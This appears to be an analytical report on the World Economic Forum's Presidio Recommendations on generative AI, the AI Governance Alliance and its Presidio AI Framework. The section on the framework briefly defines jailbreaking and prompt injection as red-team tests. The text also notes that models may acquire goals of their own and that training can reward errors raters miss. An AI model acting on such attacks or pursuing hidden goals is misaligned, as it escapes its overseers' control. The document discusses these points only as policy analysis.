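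The Presidio Recommendations could have reduced the conflict. Governments can open up computing time, benchmarks and research results without anyone posting the weights of the most capable models. A registry limited to vetted researchers is also safer than a public download page. Recommendation 18 comes close to this, but recommendation 19 calls for "public-facing" platforms. Settling the matter would have required a threshold above which a model is too dangerous to share. The participants probably could not have agreed on one, since Li acknowledged later in June that people still disagreed about open and closed models.

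### Marked content and undisclosed machines

Under recommendation 10, companies would document the provenance of AI-generated content so that users can tell it from human work. Under recommendation 11, people in "virtual environments" should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. This is Russell's right to know, although he wanted to make it law. He was thinking of businesses that use fake friends in online worlds to sell products, and he suggested that a bot might have to declare who was paying for it.

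The Presidio Recommendations propose watermarking as a way to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but it is the wrong tool for this. A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers can't see. In one common method, the developer makes the model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule. Software that has the rule can then check whether those words appear more often than chance would explain. Someone chatting with a customer-service bot is unlikely to have this software, so a plain notice at the top of the chat would work better.

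Even a perfect watermark would show that a model generated the text, but not whether a person or a bot sent it. A person might paste a watermarked paragraph from ChatGPT into a conversation, or a bot might send a message that a human wrote in advance, which would have no watermark. Watermarking belongs in recommendation 10, and even there it has the problem Hooker raised, that edited text is harder to detect.

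European law now separates the two. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, as Kovalchuk explains in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026). Providers also have to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content, and the people and organisations using the systems have to disclose deepfakes. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), so it now covers them too. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules as €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for general-purpose models. It adds that nobody has to label content published before the rules applied.

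The EU has therefore made binding much of what recommendations 10 and 11 call for. The recommendations deserve little credit for the idea, because the Commission's original 2021 draft already included a duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes.

### A global initiative without powers

Under recommendation 21, policymakers "should consider devoting efforts towards creating" a global AI governance initiative. It would bring together experts from many fields, promote understanding of responsible AI, widen access to infrastructure and help countries coordinate their responses. The initiative would have no power to carry out inspections, unlike Hodes's model for world regulation, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

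The Presidio Recommendations don't connect this initiative with the international agency suggested in recommendation 13, which would oversee reviews of models and products and would need far more power. The milder version may have been easier for people like Wolf to accept. But he doubted whether a body covering all of AI could produce anything concrete, and that doubt is more reasonable if the body has no powers.

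### Dangers the authors do not name

The recommendations do not mention a pause, loss of control or human extinction. In April, Schwab and Li had listed "existential risks to humankind" among the possible dangers of AI. Li was also the first-named author of the June text, so the omission is hardly an oversight. The recommendations include the pause letter's demands for auditing, certification and watermarks, but not those for liability and the tracking of large pools of computing power.

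Canca and others thought attention should go to harms already under way, but the words "bias", "fairness", "privacy" and "disinformation" are missing from the recommendations too. Fairness and privacy appear only in the job titles of contributors from ByteDance, TikTok and Meta. The recommendations refer to "unforeseen outcomes" and "potential risks" but, apart from disruption to people's work, rarely identify what might go wrong. Canca did get something she wanted in recommendations 2 and 23, on helping the public understand the technology. She had hoped that people who understood the real risks would demand better rules.

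Recommendations 3 and 4 treat alignment as a question of human values. They call for developers to discuss values while designing models and to collect feedback that represents the models' users. Companies already trained models on human ratings, so more representative raters would change whose preferences a model learns. That is worth doing, but it wouldn't help raters who can't tell that an answer is wrong, and it doesn't address Russell's worry that a model may acquire goals of its own.

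Rossi had told the World Economic Forum that existing safeguards were mostly filters added to a finished model, and that researchers would have to find ways to build values into the model itself. The Presidio Recommendations say only, in recommendation 3, that the challenge "needs to be further acknowledged and addressed". This may be a fair report of where the discussion stood, since Canca had heard no great solution in her breakout sessions.

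### The case for a text without numbers

The Presidio Recommendations set no deadlines, thresholds or penalties. The pause letter specified a benchmark (GPT-4) and a period (six months), and much of the argument that followed was about those two details. A threshold in the Presidio text would have forced participants to argue about whose models fell above it. Without one, the Forum could publish a single list with contributors from rival companies (Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and ByteDance), as well as academics and officials who wanted to regulate those companies.

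The list was of some use in June 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft. An official in a country with no draft law could take a reasonable set of subjects to cover from it. Independent audits and licences were also easier to defend once they appeared in a document from a business-friendly organisation. The pause letter's signatories had asked for auditing and certification in March, but companies could dismiss that letter as an attack on their work. Recommendation 13 came out of a meeting where more than half of the named participants were from business.

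The value of this agreement depends on what the companies gave up for it. Licensing could have hurt them badly by delaying some models and keeping others off the market, but the Presidio Recommendations made it optional. A large company might welcome licences that its smaller competitors could not afford. The Forum never stated that the contributors endorsed every recommendation, so a company with an employee listed as a contributor could still oppose licensing when a legislator proposed it.

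## The AI Governance Alliance and the reception of the recommendations

On 15 June 2023, the day after it published the recommendations, the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to continue the summit's work. The alliance was open to companies, governments, universities and civil society groups. Its three areas of work were safe systems, responsible use by organisations, and governance and regulation. The launch release from the World Economic Forum (2023) includes endorsements from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but none from a government, a university or a civil society group. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, argued in his endorsement for developing powerful technologies openly, which was Meta's position in the dispute over open models.

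The Forum had already launched a similar alliance, the Global AI Action Alliance, in January 2021 to support organisations working on AI governance and publicise ethical frameworks, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*. Devex's *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation* reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was one of its two co-chairs.

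Pomeroy interviewed Li for the last episode of the podcast series before she travelled to the Forum's summer meeting in Tianjin, China. Li explained why the Forum wanted another alliance, saying that many already existed but that this one could be "much more action-oriented" (World Economic Forum, 2023). Its working groups would share their first findings by a second summit in November.

Li also hoped for conclusions that all the members could accept, from big companies to consumers. That is a difficult standard for an alliance that wants action, because the members with the most to lose from a strict rule can block it by not accepting it. On open models, for example, Meta and a cautious regulator could probably agree only that the question needs more thought.

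### The second San Francisco summit

The second summit took place in San Francisco from 13 to 15 November 2023. More than 200 people attended, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023), about twice as many as in April. It was also a little less private, as the Forum's programme lists public speakers for three sessions and the Forum filmed at least one of them. In that session, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI, appeared with three people from the April lists: Hooker, Manchón and Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services.

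In October the US government issued an executive order on AI, and the G7 countries produced a code of conduct for companies developing advanced systems. The British government then held a summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a joint declaration. Li told the World Economic Forum (2023) that its second summit was a response to these actions. The Forum had warned in April that the chance to guide AI was closing, but by November it was following governments as much as leading them.

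The argument over whether to regulate AI models or their uses continued. In an interview for the same podcast episode, Ng said that medical devices, self-driving cars and loan approval software all deserved regulation, but that regulating the "raw technology" would be a huge mistake. He compared AI to electricity, which can electrocute people but which nobody would give up. Rossi and Wolf had taken the same position in April. The comparison gives it little support, since governments have safety rules for power stations and grids as well as for appliances. Hooker said she found the existential threat less interesting than the ways models already fail.

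The participants called for a robust international framework for governing AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). They also wanted poorer countries to have better access to data, computing power and training. They agreed that the debate over open models needed clear definitions and careful thought about benefits and downsides. Li said the summit had produced "practical plans", which the Forum would publish at Davos in January.

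### How the Presidio AI Framework works

The alliance released three briefing papers at Davos on 18 January 2024 (World Economic Forum, 2024). *Generative AI Governance* (World Economic Forum, 2024), which the consulting firm Accenture worked on, compares national approaches and argues for international standards. IBM Consulting worked on the other two (Li, *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*). One is a guide for organisations that want to adopt generative AI. The other, the *Presidio AI Framework* (World Economic Forum, 2024), doesn't cite the Presidio Recommendations despite its name.

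The framework is a scheme for deciding who should add which safeguards to a generative model, and when. In the case of a tool that summarises doctors' notes, the AI company that trains the general model is the model creator, the software firm that adapts it to medical notes and builds it into a product is the model adapter, and a doctor who uses the product is an application user. Someone who types questions directly into the AI company's own chatbot is a model user. Validators, who work for the creator or the adapter, test the model, and outside auditors can certify it before release.

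The life cycle's five phases are managing data, building the model, releasing it, adapting it, and using it, either directly or inside an application. The Presidio AI Framework highlights two safeguards, which it calls "guardrails", for each of the building, release and adaptation phases.

| Phase | Who acts | Highlighted safeguards | Weaknesses the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Model creator | Red teaming; training on human ratings | Testers may miss unknown risks; ratings can add new biases |
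| Release | Model creator | Documentation; restrictions on use | No clear line between proprietary and required information; a need for standard licences and better filtering tools |
| Adaptation | Model adapter | Monitoring for drift; watermarks | People can remove watermarks or paraphrase the text |

In the building phase, red teams would test whether the model invents facts, reveals personal information or produces toxic content. They would also try jailbreaking (prompting the model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (inserting instructions that override the developer's). To train the main model on human ratings, the creator first trains a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then uses those predictions to adjust the main model. According to the paper, this process "ensures the reliability and alignment" of the model's output, but that claim is far too strong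 because raters reward mistakes they don't notice.

At release, the creator documents the model's data, design and limits so that the software firm can judge whether it suits medical notes. The creator can also forbid some uses in the licence, track who is using the model and block harmful requests. The adapter watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the model performs. The tool might get worse at summarising as new drugs and abbreviations appear in the notes, so the software firm would keep measuring its accuracy after launch.

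The paper's main advice is to "shift left", a term from software engineering for testing a product earlier in its development. It recommends that creators add some safeguards while building a model instead of waiting until its release, and add others at release instead of leaving them to adapters and users. It also recommends that adapters deal with the risks of a particular use before they build the model into an application.

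The paper's best example is a person who exercises a legal right to have a company delete their data. If a model has already learned from the data, the creator may have to retrain it at great cost, and an adapter may struggle to keep the information out of the model's output. Leaving the data out in the first place would have been cheaper. By the same logic, many safeguards should be applied when choosing training data, yet none of the six the paper highlights involves choosing or filtering data.

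Sharing responsibility this way makes sense because the software firm can't retrain the general model and the AI company can't foresee every hospital that will use it. But it also gives each company someone else to blame. If the tool leaves an allergy out of a summary and the doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the framework helps identify which safeguard was missing, but it doesn't settle who has to pay. Nor does it settle what happens to a creator who skips red teaming. The governance paper covers regulation instead.

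They are clearer than the recommendations about open models. They distinguish five levels of access, from models that stay inside the company to ones that anyone can download, inspect and change. They acknowledge the benefits of openness but, unlike the recommendations, warn that it can make misuse more likely, including deepfakes and the creation of biologically harmful compounds. Like the recommendations, they set no threshold for release, and call only for careful analysis and consensus.

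The framework develops perhaps a quarter of the 30 recommendations. It goes furthest on shared terminology (recommendation 1), red teaming (6), model release (7), traceability and provenance (9 and 10) and openness about how developers work (12). Recommendation 6 called for a diverse group of testers, but the framework doesn't specify who they should be. It follows recommendation 13 in giving outside auditors a role, but leaves out the international agency and the licences. It also omits telling users when they are dealing with a machine, sandboxes, copyright reform and nearly everything from recommendation 17 onwards, including support for workers and AI literacy. The governance paper covers international coordination, and the announcement of all three papers emphasises access for developing countries.

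### From three areas of work to seven

The alliance's next large publication on regulation was the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, written with Accenture and published in October 2024. It gives policymakers a framework for closing gaps in existing rules and anticipating new problems.

Since then the alliance has published more about using AI than about restraining it. Its partners have included the consulting firms Accenture, Capgemini, KPMG, Bain and Kearney, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*. In June 2026 the alliance published its latest two reports, one with Kearney on redesigning companies around AI and one with Accenture on AI and business transformation in Asia. It also runs an awards programme, MINDS, for organisations that use AI well. Nearly half of the projects the programme had recognised by January 2026 were Chinese, according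 to Xinhua's *World Economic Forum announces "AI Solutions Stars", nearly half from China* (2026).

Work on safeguards has continued. A May 2026 report, written with Capgemini, proposes a profile for each AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. The profile sets out what the agent can do and what it is allowed to do. This approach is similar to that of the Presidio AI Framework, but probably more useful to a company that has to decide whether an agent may spend money or delete files. However, safety and governance are now only two of the seven areas of work in the World Economic Forum's *Initiatives*, compared with two of three in 2023. The other five are industry transformation, companies built around AI, regional competitiveness, energy and the awards.

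The alliance has also dropped "governance" from its name and is now the AI Global Alliance, which keeps the abbreviation AIGA. The Forum's pages about the alliance give neither a date nor a reason for the change. *AI Agents in Action*, which the Forum published on 27 November 2025, still uses the old name in a foreword by Li and a Capgemini executive, so the new one probably dates from December 2025 or later. The Forum also uses the new name retrospectively. The timeline in its *About the AI Global Alliance* lists the launch of the "AI Global Alliance" under June 2023. The change may reflect the recent reports on adoption, although the governance group still exists.

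The alliance has more than doubled in size since January 2024, though it's hard to tell exactly how much it has grown. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024) reported more than 250 members from over 200 organisations that month. The Forum's current page about the alliance gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while the alliance's home page, the Forum's *AI Global Alliance*, gives more than 1,200 individual members and more than 600 organisations. The two pages may date from different months or count members differently.

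### Coverage, citations and use

The press mostly repeated what the Forum had written. Modern Diplomacy's *Business, Academia and Government Collaborate on Generative AI Development* (2023) reprints the release that followed the April summit. *World Economic Forum launches AI Governance Alliance*, in the Australian outlet Digital Nation, closely follows the Forum's release, but its writer added that the UN secretary-general had backed the idea of an international AI watchdog earlier that week. In January 2024, Pharmaceutical Technology's *Davos AI Governance Alliance calls for stronger global collaboration* quoted Li's statement from the press release.

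A few organisations wrote summaries. The Irish Computer Society's *WEF Publishes Recommendations on Generative AI* (2023) describes the 30 recommendations in two short paragraphs. Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio AI Framework* describes the framework at greater length, and the audit firm Schellman's *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers* summarises all three January papers. These are useful to somebody who doesn't want to read the originals, but they contain no evaluation.

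Independent criticism of the recommendations is even scarcer. Web searches found none, and two searches of arXiv, a preprint server widely used by AI researchers, found no paper citing the document. Those two searches did not cover law reviews, policy journals or books, and the recommendations have probably been cited somewhere. But they clearly did not start an argument among AI researchers as the pause letter did. One likely reason is that they contained little to oppose, whereas the letter asked particular companies to stop doing something, which gave those companies and their supporters a reason to respond.

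There is also little evidence that anyone has used the World Economic Forum's recommendations. A travel-industry directory lists them as a toolkit, and Beamery, whose co-founder contributed to them, promotes them on its website. AI Commons, the summit's co-host, cites them in *Responsible Generative AI Leadership Meeting*, its page about a later event. None of this shows that a company changed how it builds or releases a model. Later laws that resemble the recommendations don't show that they had influence either, because many of the ideas were already in the pause letter or the draft EU AI Act.

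Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, said in Tianjin in June 2023 that her government had adopted a national AI policy about a month earlier, with help from the Forum and its centre there. Rwanda is the government most likely to have used the Forum's work, but by her account it adopted the policy before the Forum published the recommendations. In the Forum's press release of January 2024, she and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, described their countries' work with the alliance, but neither mentioned the recommendations.

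### Talk, corporate influence and the lack of a mandate

Meetings like the Forum's have drawn more criticism than this document has. Khalfan Belhoul, who heads the Dubai Future Foundation, a government-backed agency, raised a common complaint in his podcast interview at the November summit, that large gatherings are "all about conversation without action". He thought the alliance could answer it by running a pilot project in one sector, such as the media, and turning it into a standard if it worked. The alliance's timeline to June 2026 includes many reports and a couple of retreats but no such pilot. The MINDS awards come closest, but they recognise projects that companies have already carried out for their own reasons.

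A more serious worry is that companies use the process to shape the rules they will have to follow. IBM is the clearest case. Its chief executive co-chaired the 2021 alliance, Rossi co-chaired the April summit, and its vice-chairman endorsed the new alliance at the launch. Seven of the ten people named as leading the work on the Presidio AI Framework came from IBM, and the other three came from the Forum. The framework refers readers to a paper by IBM's ethics board for a definition of the risks. IBM and Accenture also sell advice on adopting AI, so both could gain business from organisations trying to follow the papers.

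The framework's working group was broader, with 61 people, at least 11 of whom were on the April lists. Richard Mallah came from the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and Mark Nitzberg from a Berkeley research centre that works on keeping AI under human control. But most members worked for companies, and nobody came from a government ministry or a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are missing from the group's list, as they were from the April lists.

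IBM's role does not make the Presidio AI Framework wrong. The paper acknowledges the weaknesses of its safeguards, and red teaming and documentation are good ideas whoever proposes them. Corporate influence is easier to suspect in what the paper leaves out, such as penalties and licences. According to its disclaimer and acknowledgements, the findings may not represent the views of the Forum, all its members, or the people and organisations involved. A company can therefore be credited in the paper without promising to adopt any of its safeguards.

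The Forum's lack of a mandate is a separate problem. No electorate chose it, and no government has to follow its advice. Javier Surasky, a blogger on international affairs, argues in *Artificial Intelligence at the World Economic Forum in Davos 2026* (2026) that gatherings like Davos cannot make binding rules, but that the priorities countries set there lead to real policies. If he is right, it matters a great deal who gets a seat. Government-run summits have a similar problem. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* notes that the initiatives from India's AI summit are also voluntary, and warns that much of the world may end up renting its models from large technology companies.

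The World Economic Forum's *Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration* argues that governments can't do the job alone, because AI is advancing so quickly that regulators are struggling to keep up. It proposes that public and private organisations work on the risks together. The argument has some merit, because AI companies know things about their models that no ministry can find out without their help. But it is a better argument for consulting companies than for letting them help write the conclusions, since a legislator can question IBM's engineers and then draft the law without them.

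Critics of corporate influence also have to explain how documents with so little visible uptake could have done much harm. Most plausibly, the influence comes from the meetings, where a minister can spend three days with executives and hardly any time with their opponents. Those conversations might well change a policy, but because they are off the record, outsiders have almost no way to check.
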